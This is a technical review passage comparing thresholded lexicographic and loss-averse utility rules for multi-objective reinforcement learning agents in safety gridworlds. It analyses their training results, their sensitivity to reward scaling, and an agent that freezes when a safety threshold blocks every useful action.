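2. Otherwise, it replaces each action's alignment value Q with min(Q, t).
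3. It keeps the actions for which this capped value is highest. If any actions reach the threshold, they all stay. If none does, only the least harmful remains.
4. Among the actions it has kept, it takes the one with the highest primary Q-value.

Suppose t is −0.1, and the agent is at the source in BreakableBottles with one bottle in hand. If it sets off now, it expects an alignment score of 0, which the cap lowers to −0.1. If it picks up a second bottle, it has a 27% chance of breaking one, so it expects −0.27. Step 3 keeps only the first action, so the agent sets off without comparing the two actions' primary points. Picking up the second bottle would have earned about 42 primary points on average over the whole run, instead of 36.

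A designer could instead put the threshold on the primary objective, so that the agent does a set amount of work and then minimises its impact. With a threshold of 30, both plans qualify, and the agent carries the bottles one at a time because that does less damage. With a threshold of 40, only the risky plan qualifies. A third version, which is closer to maximin, has thresholds on both objectives. The choice matters most when the agent can't do the job safely. An agent with the threshold on alignment then leaves the job undone, whereas one with the threshold on the primary objective does the job despite the damage.

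### Comparison with the weighted sum

Vamplew and colleagues found that thresholded rules could produce policies that balanced the two objectives. Smith and colleagues confirmed this for TLO^A. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, tested it for another 100, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They also multiplied one objective's scores by various factors without changing the threshold. The table gives the average R* after training.

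| Task | Equal-weight sum | Sum with alignment × 100 | TLO^A | TLO^A with alignment ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | −4.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 |

An agent that maximizes the equally weighted sum fails wherever damage is possible. Closing the doors takes two extra moves and saves only one point of alignment, so the agent leaves them open. In Sokoban, it pushes the box into the corner. TLO^A gets the best result on these tasks and loses almost nothing in UnbreakableBottles.

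But the second column shows that a weighted sum does just as well once alignment counts a hundred times as much. These tasks therefore show that equal weights were a bad choice, not that a threshold can do something weights can't. Deep Sea Treasure does show such an advantage for other non-linear rules. A designer would still have had to find the right weight. A factor of 10 was enough in Doors and nearly enough in BreakableBottles, but in Sokoban the agent still put the box in the corner.

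The threshold also has to suit the scale of the alignment scores. When Smith and colleagues divided these scores by ten, an open door counted as −0.1 instead of −1. The score evidently no longer fell below the threshold, and TLO^A behaved just like the careless weighted-sum agent. When they multiplied the alignment scores by 100 instead, TLO^A's result in UnbreakableBottles dropped to 37.8, close to the 36 points for carrying one bottle at a time, so the agent had apparently become needlessly cautious.

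Multiplying the primary scores by factors from 0.01 to 100 made practically no difference to TLO^A's performance after training. This was expected, because TLO doesn't need scores to share a scale. The weighted sum no longer performed well in BreakableBottles, Sokoban and Doors when the primary scores were scaled up.

### The agent that stops

TLO^A had a problem during training that is not visible in its final scores. Vamplew and colleagues had noticed that the agent sometimes stops doing anything useful when the risk of breaching the threshold is too high.

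In BreakableBottles, this can happen when an exploratory action leaves the agent at the source with two bottles. It can move left, move right or try to pick something up, but it cannot put a bottle down. Walking to the destination has an expected alignment score of −0.27, which is below the threshold. Trying to pick up a third bottle has no effect, so its alignment score is 0. Step 3 therefore eliminates the only action that would complete the task. The agent loses a primary point for each wasted step, but it uses the primary score only to choose between actions that pass the filter, and all of those waste time.

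Smith and colleagues saw the primary score level off at around episode 2,000 in some runs and recover only around episode 4,000. The score recovered because the agents' exploratory choices became less random as a temperature parameter fell from 10 to 0.01 over training. Once an agent has learned the risk of carrying two bottles, it picks up the second one only when exploring, and it stops doing so as the temperature falls.

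Lower exploration keeps the agent from ending up with two bottles, but it doesn't correct the rule that made the agent freeze when it held them. If someone handed it a second bottle after training, it would presumably freeze again, and a test in which it always starts with empty hands wouldn't reveal this.

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum doesn't freeze in this way, because it loses a point for every step it waits, without limit, while walking adds only a fixed amount of risk. This probably explains most of the gap during learning in BreakableBottles, where R* averaged 6.1 for the weighted sum with alignment multiplied by 100 and 1.8 for TLO^A. On the other three tasks, the two were within 0.4 points of each other.

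Smith and colleagues think freezing is probably the best policy if a minimum level of safety is essential and the job is optional. They would prefer a different rule, such as their smooth curve SFELLA, if the agent has to learn quickly or if neglecting the job is also dangerous. For example, a robot that freezes while carrying someone's medicine may cause harm.

### When lexicographic learning converges

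TLO^A learns with an adapted form of Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q-values. For a long time, no one had a proof for this adaptation. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) supplied one in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for the strict version of the problem, the fixed-order rule LexMax. Their agent keeps a table of Q-values for each objective. At every step it discards actions whose Q-value for the first objective is more than a small tolerance τ below the best, then does the same for the second objective, and so on. When it updates its estimates for a lower objective, it considers only the actions it kept after filtering on the higher ones.

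They proved that this process converges to the right policy under five conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and rewards must be bounded. Either later rewards must count for less, or every policy must eventually end the episode. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its updates must shrink at a suitable rate. τ must be smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions.

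Skalse and colleagues call the last condition quite strong because in general nobody can calculate the smallest gap beforehand. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, but a lower-priority objective affects the choice only when there is a tie. They presumably mean the smallest gap between values that differ. For an arbitrary τ and a discount factor γ below 1, they prove only that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). This bound is 1 point if τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

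They also adapted methods that adjust the policy directly. These improve the first objective, then improve the second more slowly while keeping the first near the level it reached. The adapted methods keep whatever guarantees the original single-objective versions have.

The experiments, in which safety came first and reward second, are less reassuring than the theorems. In a large gridworld with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, the agent that relied on Q-values was the safest but earned no reward, much like the frozen bottle carrier. Two of the policy-adjusting agents did better, earning the most reward with about average safety. In a simulation of a busy road junction, every method crashed about as often as a driver acting at random, yet still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but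 it looks more like the opposite for an agent that is supposed to put safety first, because the agent learns to pursue its second priority when it can't learn to achieve its first.

The proofs also don't cover the thresholds that matter in practice. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) describe lexicographic learning as optimising each objective "reasonably well" before moving to the next. But the convergence theorem covers only a very small tolerance, so it doesn't extend to an agent that treats all scores above a chosen threshold as equal.

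### Tasks that thresholded Q-learning cannot solve

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning often fails with thresholds of this more practical kind. Whether it works depends on when the agent receives the reward for the thresholded objective and whether the other objective gives the agent a reason to finish the task.

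Vamplew and others had shown in 2011 that the method fails when the thresholded objective gives rewards during an episode, not only at the end, because Q-values cover only future rewards. Suppose a designer allows the agent one broken bottle per run. After the first breakage, the agent's estimates start again from zero, so it in effect has a new allowance. TLO^A avoids this problem in BreakableBottles because its threshold is so close to zero that there is no allowance to renew. Smith and colleagues tried adding a record of past rewards to the agent's state in these tasks and found no improvement, which is consistent with this explanation.

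The failure that Tercan and Prabhu discovered occurs when the thresholded objective is to reach a goal and the second objective gives no reason to hurry. In their simplest maze, the agent's first objective is to reach the goal and its second is to avoid a bad tile, which lies directly between the start and the goal. The straight route takes two moves, and the detour around the tile takes four. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. At the start, going straight has a value of 9 and the detour a value of 7.29. If the threshold is higher than 7.29, the agent crosses the bad tile. If it is 7.29 or lower, the agent takes the detour. Once the agent is beside the goal, entering it is worth 10 and bumping into the wall is worth 9, since the agent could still enter on the next move. Both values meet the threshold and neither move touches the bad tile, so the agent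 has no reason to prefer entering the goal, then or on any later step, and may never arrive.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used slack instead of a fixed threshold, so the agent keeps as options all actions whose value is within a set distance of the best one's. This doesn't help in the maze, where the slack has to be at least 1.71 to allow the detour and less than 1 to stop the agent from loitering beside the goal. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that both requirements can be met only if each step of delay multiplies rewards by less than about 0.62, far below the usual values. Deep Sea Treasure avoids the problem because its time penalty pushes the submarine to finish.

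All these versions apply the same threshold or slack in every cell, although the value of being on course for the goal rises as the agent approaches it. Tercan and Prabhu's alternative applies the threshold once, to the score of the whole run from the starting point. The agent can then take a detour and still meet the threshold if it ends at the goal, but not if it delays forever.

Their method builds on REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that plays out an episode, then shifts the policy's parameters towards choices that led to higher scores. For each objective, the method calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise that objective fastest. It follows the gradient of the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold. If that direction would lower a more important objective, the algorithm bends it into a cone around the more important objective's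 gradient. A parameter, Δ, sets how narrow the cone is, and a narrow cone leaves a safety margin. The margin is useful because a direction that is harmless for an infinitely small step can still lower the more important objective when the step has a real size.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that sufficiently small steps never lower the protected objectives if all the objectives are smooth and concave functions of the parameters. The scores of a neural-network policy generally aren't concave, so the case for the method depends more on experiments. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles was the first priority and speed the second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad tiles second, 4 of 10 did. In a larger task with six objectives, the method found the right answer at a suitable Δ, while thresholded Q-learning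 did not. But a success rate of 4 in 10 on a small maze is far too low to rely on for safety.

### Who sets the line

A threshold needs no exchange rate between bottles and minutes, and it also requires less of the designer beforehand. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer who uses weights may need to know the scores of all the options in advance to find weights that select the right one. An order of importance and a few thresholds are easier to state. Smith and colleagues add that TLO may limit the damage from unexpectedly large rewards, since the agent won't breach the threshold for any amount of primary reward while a safer action is available.

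However, the rule does imply extreme exchange rates. With a threshold of −0.1, the agent would accept a 9% chance of breaking a bottle to save a single step, but it would refuse an 11% chance to save a thousand steps, as long as some safer plan existed. Few people value bottles that way. A threshold makes more sense where harm rises sharply at a certain point, as with the crew's air, than where it increases gradually.

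The designer also has to know where to set the threshold. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas give this as their first reason for avoiding thresholds. It is easy in the gridworlds, where a careful agent can always finish without lasting damage, so a threshold just below zero works. In a task where every plan does some harm, no action would reach that threshold, and the agent would minimise harm without regard to the job. If the designer lowered the threshold to allow for this, the agent would have no reason to avoid harm that left its safety score above the threshold. With dozens of objectives, the designer would have to make this judgement for each one.

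Strict lexicographic learning doesn't require the designer to choose a safety threshold. Skalse and colleagues recommend it when a designer wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe a policy can be. But the agent will give up any amount of work for the smallest measurable gain in safety, so it may stay put if every movement carries some risk.

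## Replacing the threshold with a smooth loss-averse curve

With a threshold, an agent ignores the job until it has met the safety limit, and ignores further changes in safety once it has. Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that always responds to both scores. Their agent passes each score through a curve before adding them, so that each further gain counts for less and each further loss counts for more. They hoped it would be as careful as TLO^A in the four gridworlds without freezing, and that the designer would no longer have to choose a threshold.

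### What the curve had to do

Smith and colleagues began by requiring a rule that mainly improves whichever objective is doing worst but also responds to gains, because an agent that only avoids harm has no practical use. The rule also had to handle many objectives, since there is no obvious limit to the number of things people value.

The curve should also keep losses negative, gains positive and zero at zero, a property Smith and colleagues call *zero-point consistency*. This lets an agent compare an action with doing nothing, as well as with other actions. For most of their curves, they also treat all objectives alike instead of labelling some as safety and others as work. Whichever objective falls furthest below zero then takes priority, much as thirst takes priority over hunger in an animal short of water.

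Another motive was *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If no single measure can dominate the total, the agent may optimize each one less aggressively. Smith and colleagues did not test this idea.

Their doubts about exchange rates between values are hard to reconcile with the method, because any formula that adds up curved scores sets an exchange rate at every point. The designer can choose only how that rate changes with the scores.

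### Four curves

**ELA**, or exponential loss aversion, is the exponential curve from the opening example of loss aversion:

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

The smooth loss-averse curve leads to the same choices as MORE, a rule Rolf proposed in 2020, because the two differ only by a constant. The curve's value levels off at 1, so raising a score from 4 to 40 adds less than 0.02.

**SFELLA**, or split-function exp-log loss aversion, keeps the exponential for losses and uses a logarithm for gains, which never levels off completely:

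f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x > 0
f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x ≤ 0

**LELA**, or linear-exponential loss aversion, adds the original score to ELA:

f(x) = x + 1 − exp(−x)

An extra point is therefore always worth at least 1, however high the score already is.

**SEBA**, or squared error based alignment, is the only one of the four that treats the two kinds of objective differently. It leaves primary scores as they are and turns an alignment score x into −x². A harm of 3 counts as 9, but a harm of 0.3 counts as only 0.09, less than in a plain sum. SEBA requires alignment scores that are never positive, such as the negative distance from an ideal temperature.

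The table applies the curves to the three actions from the first section and adds up the results.

| Rule | A = (10, −3) | B = (4, 0) | C = (1, 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | −18.09 | 0.98 | 1.26 | C |
| SFELLA | −16.69 | 1.61 | 1.39 | B |
| LELA | −11.09 | 4.98 | 3.26 | B |
| SEBA | 1 | 4 | not valid | B |

ELA selects C because it scores 4 points of work almost the same as 10, and scores two small gains above one larger gain. SFELLA scores B's 4 points high enough to put B ahead. SEBA can't score C sensibly because C's alignment score is positive, and squaring it would turn the improvement into a penalty.

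### How SFELLA treats gains and losses

SFELLA uses ln(1 + x) for gains and an exponential for losses because neither formula works well for both. ln(1 + x) falls to minus infinity as x approaches −1, so it is undefined for losses of 1 or more. The exponential is defined for any loss but is nearly flat for large gains.

The two halves join smoothly at zero, where both have a value of 0, a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −1, so there is no kink like the one in Kahneman and Tversky's curve. As a result, SFELLA is hardly loss-averse for small amounts. A loss of 0.1 counts 1.1 times as much as a gain of 0.1. The ratio rises to 2.5 for amounts of 1, almost 14 for 3, and more than 9,000 for 10.

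Which rule SFELLA resembles therefore depends on the scale of the scores. If a designer multiplies every score x by the same very small factor k, f(kx) is close to kx − k²x²/2. The first term dominates, so the agent ranks options by the sum of their scores. The second term matters only when those sums are nearly equal, and it favours the option with more even scores.

When k is very large, the result depends on whether an option includes a loss. For options whose scores are all positive, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

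Σ ln(1 + kxᵢ) = ln Π(1 + kxᵢ)

The agent then ranks these options by the product of their scores, which is much milder than maximin. For example, it prefers (2, 12), with a product of 24, to (3, 5), with a product of 15, although maximin would choose (3, 5). If an option includes a loss, the term exp(−kxᵢ) for the worst loss outgrows everything else, so the agent ranks such options by their worst loss and puts them all below any option without a loss.

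The units of a single objective matter too. Suppose an engineer records damage in a unit ten times as large, which multiplies every alignment score by 0.1. The actions become (10, −0.3), (4, 0) and (1, 0.1), and their SFELLA values become 2.05, 1.61 and 0.79. The agent now chooses A instead of B, although the damage is the same. It chooses A if the scaling factor is below about 0.19, B if it is between 0.19 and 1.5, and C if it is above 1.5.

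SFELLA's choice also depends on where zero is set. If the designer subtracts 1 from every score of every action, SFELLA selects C instead of B. If the designer adds 10 to the original scores, it selects A. ELA, like soft maximin, is unaffected by such shifts and selects C in all these cases. A designer who prefers SFELLA for its response to gains therefore has to decide what counts as zero, as well as what counts as one unit.

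### Performance during learning

Smith and colleagues tested the new curves alongside TLO^A and the weighted sum in their first experiment. They focused on the average R* over the 5,000 training episodes. This average matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where every mistake it makes while learning does damage.

| Task | ELA | SEBA | SFELLA | Equal-weight sum | TLO^A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
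| BreakableBottles | 4.08 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 16.35 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Sokoban | 5.28 | −14.98 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 |
| Doors | −9.33 | −0.48 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 |

SFELLA did better than TLO^A in every task except Sokoban. The abstract's claim that SFELLA learned faster on three of the four tasks is therefore correct, but its lead is large only in BreakableBottles. SFELLA avoided TLO^A's freezing there because every wasted step lowers the agent's score, as it does with the weighted sum.

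The weighted sum narrowly beat both SFELLA and TLO^A in UnbreakableBottles. An agent in this task can pick up whatever it drops, so extra caution only slows it down. With alignment scores multiplied by 100, the gap became much wider, with averages of 27.42 for the sum, 18.67 for SFELLA and 14.60 for TLO^A.

Some of SFELLA's success probably comes from the size of the rewards in these tasks. A careful agent earns about 40 primary points. At that score the logarithm has a slope of 1/41, while the alignment curve has a slope of 1 near zero, so a small harm weighs 41 times as much as an equal change in the primary score. That ratio happens to be close to the 50 points that R* deducts for a broken bottle. If the task had been worth 2 points, the ratio would have been 3.

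ELA's poor results in UnbreakableBottles and Doors also make sense at this scale. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 1 − exp(−40) rounds to exactly 1, so totals of 40 and 43 get the same value, and the agent has no incentive to finish sooner.

SEBA did no better than the weighted sum because the tasks gave positive alignment rewards, which SEBA is not designed for. The alignment reward in these tasks is a change in potential, so picking up a bottle earns +1. SEBA treats a future gain of 1 from cleaning up as just as bad as a future loss of 1 from making a mess. Smith and colleagues noticed this mismatch only when they looked into the poor results.

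The journal tables leave out LELA, but its scores appear in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas. During training, LELA had the best average score of the five rules in UnbreakableBottles (29.55) and Doors (8.63), but it averaged only 0.56 in BreakableBottles and −14.97 in Sokoban. LELA gives an alignment loss of 1 a penalty of 2.72, while primary points keep almost their full value. The penalty is just large enough to make the agent take two extra moves to close the doors, but not large enough to make it take a much longer route around the box in Sokoban.

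### The Sokoban result

The journal paper's abstract also says that SFELLA matched TLO^A's optimal performance after training. The results table supports this for three of the four tasks. Both agents averaged 36.0 in BreakableBottles and 43.0 in Doors, and their averages in UnbreakableBottles differed by 0.01. In Sokoban, however, SFELLA averaged 4.36 and TLO^A averaged 40.0. In their discussion of the experiment, Smith and colleagues claim equal final performance only for the other three tasks, so the abstract overstates the result.

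An average of 4.36 doesn't describe a typical agent either. An agent that pushes the box into the corner scores −4, and one that takes the careful route scores 40. If 19 out of 100 agents were careful and the rest were careless, the average would be exactly 4.36.

The shape of the curve doesn't explain why so many agents would be careless. R* deducts 50 points for a box in the corner, so a score of −4 implies that the careless route earned 46 primary points. With its alignment score of −1, that route has an SFELLA value of 2.13. The careful route, with a primary score of 40 and an alignment score of 0, has a value of 3.71, so an agent with accurate Q-values would have chosen it.

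Most of the agents therefore probably settled on the quick route before they had learned what the longer, careful one was worth. The weighted sum seems to have had the same trouble when it failed in Sokoban with alignment multiplied by 10, since the careful route should have scored 40 to the quick route's 36. TLO^A may have an advantage because it doesn't settle for a route that breaches the threshold while another action looks safe, which gives it more time to find the careful route. This would fit Smith and colleagues' suggestion that Sokoban requires an agent to get alignment right before it pursues the job.

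The results also differ between the two versions of the experiment, which is another reason for caution. In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues reported that SFELLA averaged 11.06 in Sokoban during training, slightly above TLO^A. In the journal paper, its average is −10.29. If the agent finds the careful route in only some training runs, an average over a few runs could easily be either figure.

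### Changing the units

Smith and colleagues expected a smooth curve to work better than a threshold when the scale of the rewards changed, especially the alignment rewards. They tested this by rescaling rewards by factors of 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100.

SFELLA is partly protected against growth in the primary scores. Since ln(100x) = ln 100 + ln x, making every primary total 100 times larger adds almost the same amount to every option, so the choice hardly changes. When the primary scores were 100 times their original size, SFELLA averaged 36.0 in BreakableBottles and 43.0 in Doors after training, while the weighted sum averaged 16.25 and 25.0.

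Losses have no such protection, because the exponential magnifies any change in their scale. With alignment multiplied by 100, SFELLA averaged −3.49 during training in BreakableBottles, below even TLO^A's −0.48, though it still reached 36.0 by the end. In Doors, SFELLA no longer took the careful route when alignment was multiplied by 0.01. With a factor of 0.1, it still closed the doors and scored 43.0, while TLO^A, SEBA and the weighted sum all left them open and scored 25.0.

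SFELLA did significantly better than TLO^A during training in 16 of the 32 rescaled conditions and significantly worse in 7. In the 16 conditions that rescaled alignment, it did significantly better in 6 and worse in 2 according to the table (5 and 2 according to the text). The plain weighted sum had a slightly better record in those conditions, doing better in 7 and worse in 1, partly because a larger scaling factor corrected the poor choice of equal weights.

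The results after training are less favourable to the curve. Of the 27 combinations of task and scale in BreakableBottles, Sokoban and Doors, including the original scales, the thresholded TLO^A came within one point of the best score in 21, SFELLA in 18 and the equally weighted sum in 10. SFELLA was clearly more robust to scale than the weighted sum, but less robust than TLO^A.

In the body of the paper, Smith and colleagues call the support for their prediction mixed, and later say that the finding went against it. They suggest that SFELLA may be most useful where an agent *should* react to unusually large rewards or penalties, for example by taking some risk when the stakes are high. That is a reasonable argument for the curve, but a different one from robustness. The abstract and conclusion still mention an advantage under rescaling.

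Scaling the scores also matters more in these tasks than the choice of curve. When the primary scores were multiplied by 0.01, SFELLA, SEBA, the weighted sum and TLO^A all had final scores of 36.0 in BreakableBottles, 43.0 in Doors and 40.0 in Sokoban. In UnbreakableBottles, their scores were within 0.05 of one another. Multiplying the alignment scores by 10 raised SFELLA's final score in Sokoban from 4.36 to 40.0.

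The smooth rules may also get stuck, judging by a few of the averages. In UnbreakableBottles, SFELLA's final score fell from 43.64 to 33.23 when the primary scores were 100 times larger. One run out of 100 that never finished and lost about 1,000 points would explain this drop. All four rules show gaps of about 10 or 20 points in BreakableBottles, so the problem probably isn't limited to SFELLA.

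Curves also make learning harder when the agent's estimates are noisy. Suppose an action's true alignment score is −3, but the agent is equally likely to estimate it as −2 or −4. The estimate is right on average, but the exponential curve gives −6.39 in one case and −53.60 in the other. Those values average −30.0, well below the curve's value of −19.1 at the true score. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this kind of bias for algorithms that adjust a policy directly. Its method approximates the accuracy of large batches of samples while using far fewer samples on average. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Smith and colleagues' agents had no such correction.

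### Making the curve coarser

The second experiment tried to find out why SFELLA learned quickly in BreakableBottles. Smith and colleagues suspected that smoothness was the reason, because a smooth curve responds to every change in a score. They therefore turned the curve into a staircase by rounding a score to the nearest multiple of s before applying SFELLA:

xˢ = round(x/s) × s

Smith and colleagues varied the step size s from 0.01 to 100 and rounded only one objective at a time. SFELLA's score in BreakableBottles during training was 6.61 with alignment steps of 0.01, 4.08 with steps of 1, and 1.39 with steps of 100. With steps of 100 on the primary objective instead, the score fell to −40.38. They concluded that SFELLA probably does well because it avoids coarse steps.

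Steps in the curve hurt performance when they were large enough to round away differences that mattered. A curve with steps of 0.01 did as well as the smooth version. With alignment steps of 1, a 27% risk of breaking a bottle rounds to a score of 0. With steps of 100, all the harm in the task rounds to 0, and SFELLA does about as badly as the equally weighted sum. If the steps of 100 apply to the primary objective, every total between −50 and 50 becomes 0, so the agent has no reason to finish the job.

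In UnbreakableBottles, the agent can reverse the damage, so ignoring a small risk does no harm. Rounding the alignment score more coarsely even helped a little, raising SFELLA's average from 27.94 to 28.77 as the rounding step grew from 0.01 to 1.

TLO^A also ignores large ranges of scores, but its designer placed the cut-off where it was useful in these tasks, while the staircase's cut-offs fell wherever the rounding put them. Smith and colleagues point this out and suggest that moving the steps might restore SFELLA's performance. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of having steps from the effect of having them in the wrong places.

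### Bending each reward instead of the total

In the experiments described so far, the agent learned ordinary Q-values and applied the curve only when choosing an action. Smith and colleagues also tried applying the curve to every reward as it arrived, in an experiment reported in their preprint but not in the journal paper. In that experiment, SFELLA lost its advantage over TLO^A in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO^A in Doors.

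They had expected the two methods to reach the same result in the long run and differ only in how fast the agent learned. That is true for a single recurring reward but not for a sequence of different rewards, because applying the curve to the total is not the same as applying it to each reward and adding the results. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no reward that depends only on the current state and action has a total equal to the exponential utility of the original total. The same holds for other standard risk-averse curves.

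In Doors, the agent loses 1 point per time step, and SFELLA turns each −1 into −1.72. Closing the doors takes two extra moves, for a penalty of 3.44, while the penalty for leaving a door open is only 1.72. The agent should therefore leave it open, even though applying the same curve to the totals would favour closing it.

The curve also prevents the cancellation that makes potential-based rewards useful. The −1 for opening a door and the +1 for closing it become −1.72 and +0.69, so an agent that does both receives a net penalty of 1.03.

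Smith and colleagues expected bending the rewards to make SFELLA more cautious, and were puzzled when it became worse at avoiding harm in BreakableBottles. They suggested that the agent might have been unable to explore. A simpler explanation is that the curve increased the penalty for taking time. The 25 points for delivering a bottle shrink to 3.26, while the agent loses 1.72 for each of its many steps. Two trips then carry a large penalty, so a single risky trip looks better.

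### Setting the scales

Smith and colleagues recognised that scale was a problem. They had designed SFELLA for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but a completed job in the gridworlds was worth about 40. They proposed multiplying each objective's score by a constant cᵢ, so that the sum uses f(cᵢxᵢ) instead of f(xᵢ), but they didn't test this.

They suggest choosing cᵢ so that the scores' average distance from zero, which they call the *zero-deviation*, is 1. Unlike a standard deviation, it is measured from zero rather than the mean, so rescaling doesn't turn a loss into a gain. The agent might also learn the scales and readjust them over time.

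This would stop a change of units from affecting the agent's choices, but it would make them depend on which scores the designer includes in the average. If the average covers only actions A, B and C, the primary scores have an average distance of 5 from zero, and the alignment scores 1.33. Dividing by these numbers makes SFELLA select C instead of B. If the designer then includes a fourth action with scores of (1, −30), which no sensible agent would take, the average distances become 4 and 8.5. A's damage shrinks to −0.35 on the new scale, and SFELLA selects A, which does more damage than C.

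Readjusting the scale during training could have the opposite effect. As an agent learns to avoid harm, its typical alignment score moves towards zero, so the constant for alignment grows. The agent would then treat the same broken bottle as worse and worse. A designer could avoid both problems by fixing the scale in advance, using the penalty for a reference event such as some mild action. Smith and colleagues mention this as an approach in earlier work. But someone would then have to judge how bad the reference event is compared with a unit of work, which is close to the judgement that a weighted sum requires.

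### Asking a person when the rules disagree

The second proposal concerns an agent with no good options. If an agent has dozens of objectives, almost any action may make at least one of them worse. For example, an action with an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives has a 96% chance of harming at least one. Maximin would then usually rank doing nothing above acting. SFELLA is less prone to this because a large enough gain can outweigh a small loss, but it may still reject every action if the losses are big.

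Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a human mentor when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists. If the curve and the sum lead to the same choice, even doing nothing, it need not ask. Suppose the agent can take only action A or do nothing. A's plain sum is 7, but its SFELLA score is −16.69, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent would ask. If action B were also available, the agent would take B without asking.

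The proposal is attractive because the mentor learns from the disagreement that the decision involves a large benefit on one objective and a serious loss on another. Asking would also be better than standing still when the agent is holding two bottles. However, the agent asks only when the scales are about right. If a designer underestimates the harm and the alignment scores are multiplied by 0.1, both rules favour A over doing nothing, by 9.7 to 0 and by 2.05 to 0, so the agent would go ahead without asking.

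### Combining curves with limits

Smith and colleagues also suggested combining a curve with a lexicographic order. The designer would put the safety objectives in one group and the performance objectives in another. Within each group, the agent would add up the scores transformed by the curve, so that a serious problem with one safety objective counted for more than several minor ones. The agent would then rank the safety group above the performance group. The ranking would have only two levels, even with dozens of objectives.

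The ranking would still need a threshold, because under a strict order, performance would almost never affect the choice. The designer could set one threshold for the whole group instead of one for each objective, but the agent could freeze again whenever no useful action met that threshold.

*MoSH* (2024) combines curves and limits in a different way. It lets a decision-maker set both a soft and a hard bound on each objective, on the grounds that people often have only a loose idea of what range of results they want. The method uses those bounds to narrow the search for a good compromise, so the decision-maker doesn't have to look at the whole Pareto front.

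*AETDICE* (2026) builds the limit into the curve itself. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward efficiently, and optimising for efficiency alone made it collapse. Adding a second term for safety prevented this:

f(x) = ln(x − t)

Here x is the safety score and t is a threshold at 80% of the highest safety score the robot could achieve. Well above t, a small loss of safety adds little penalty, so the robot can trade safety for efficiency. As x falls towards t, the penalty grows without limit. SFELLA's logarithm would do the same near −1, but SFELLA switches to an exponential at zero. The robot's curve gives a firmer guarantee than SFELLA does, but it is undefined at or below t, and someone still has to choose t.

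## Food, drink and gold: balancing needs over time

In the four low-impact gridworlds, a run ends when the agent finishes its job. But needs such as food and water recur, so an agent that has just met one need has to turn to another. Rolf designed MORE, the exponential rule that makes the same choices as ELA, for agents with recurring needs. His three-tile foraging task from 2020 shows why an agent shouldn't simply add its needs together.

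### Why a weighted-sum agent goes thirsty

The food is at one end, the drink is at the other, and an empty gap lies between them. At each step the agent moves or stays where it is, and its food and drink change according to the tile it stands on. Smith and colleagues replicated the task with these values:

| Tile | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Gap | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 |

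With equal weights, a step on the food tile is worth 0.01 in total, a step on the drink tile 0.002, and a step on the gap −0.002. An agent that maximizes the sum therefore goes to the food and stays there. After 1,000 steps it has gained 100 units of food and lost 90 of drink.

Changing the weights doesn't help. The agent stays on the food tile if food has more than about 48% of the weight, and on the drink tile if it has less. Close to that threshold, it stays on whichever tile it is already on, because crossing the gap carries a penalty and the other tile is hardly better.

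But the agent could easily meet both needs. One step of eating and five of drinking leave its food and drink totals 0.01 higher each. Crossing the gap and returning takes two more steps and lowers each total by 0.002, so an eight-step round trip adds 0.008 to each.

MORE, the sum of −exp(−x) over the objectives, gives the agent a reason to make that trip. Suppose the agent looks only one step ahead and ignores the gap. A step on the food tile then raises the sum only if the food total is less than about 0.01 ahead of the drink total. A step on the drink tile raises it as long as drink is less than about 0.09 ahead. Each step of eating increases food's lead over drink by 0.19, and each step of drinking reduces that lead by 0.038. So the agent eats briefly, drinks for several steps and goes back to eat.

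### What the agent has to remember

An agent standing on the gap should go one way if it is hungry and the other way if it is thirsty. Its location is the same in both cases, so it needs a record of its past rewards to know which need is greater. Smith and colleagues gave it one for each resource:

G = r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the latest reward, r₁ the one before it, and so on. The record becomes part of the agent's state, so the agent can learn different Q-values for being hungry and for being thirsty on the gap. Because the record can take any value, the agent sorts it into overlapping ranges to keep the number of entries it has to learn manageable.

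Old rewards fade by 1% per step, so a meal counts for half as much after 69 steps. If the agent gains r per step on average, its record levels off at about 100r. This is a reasonable way to represent a need if old meals stop mattering, but it would be a bad way to monitor a water tank with a slow leak, because the recorded loss would level off while the tank kept emptying.

### Adding a gold tile

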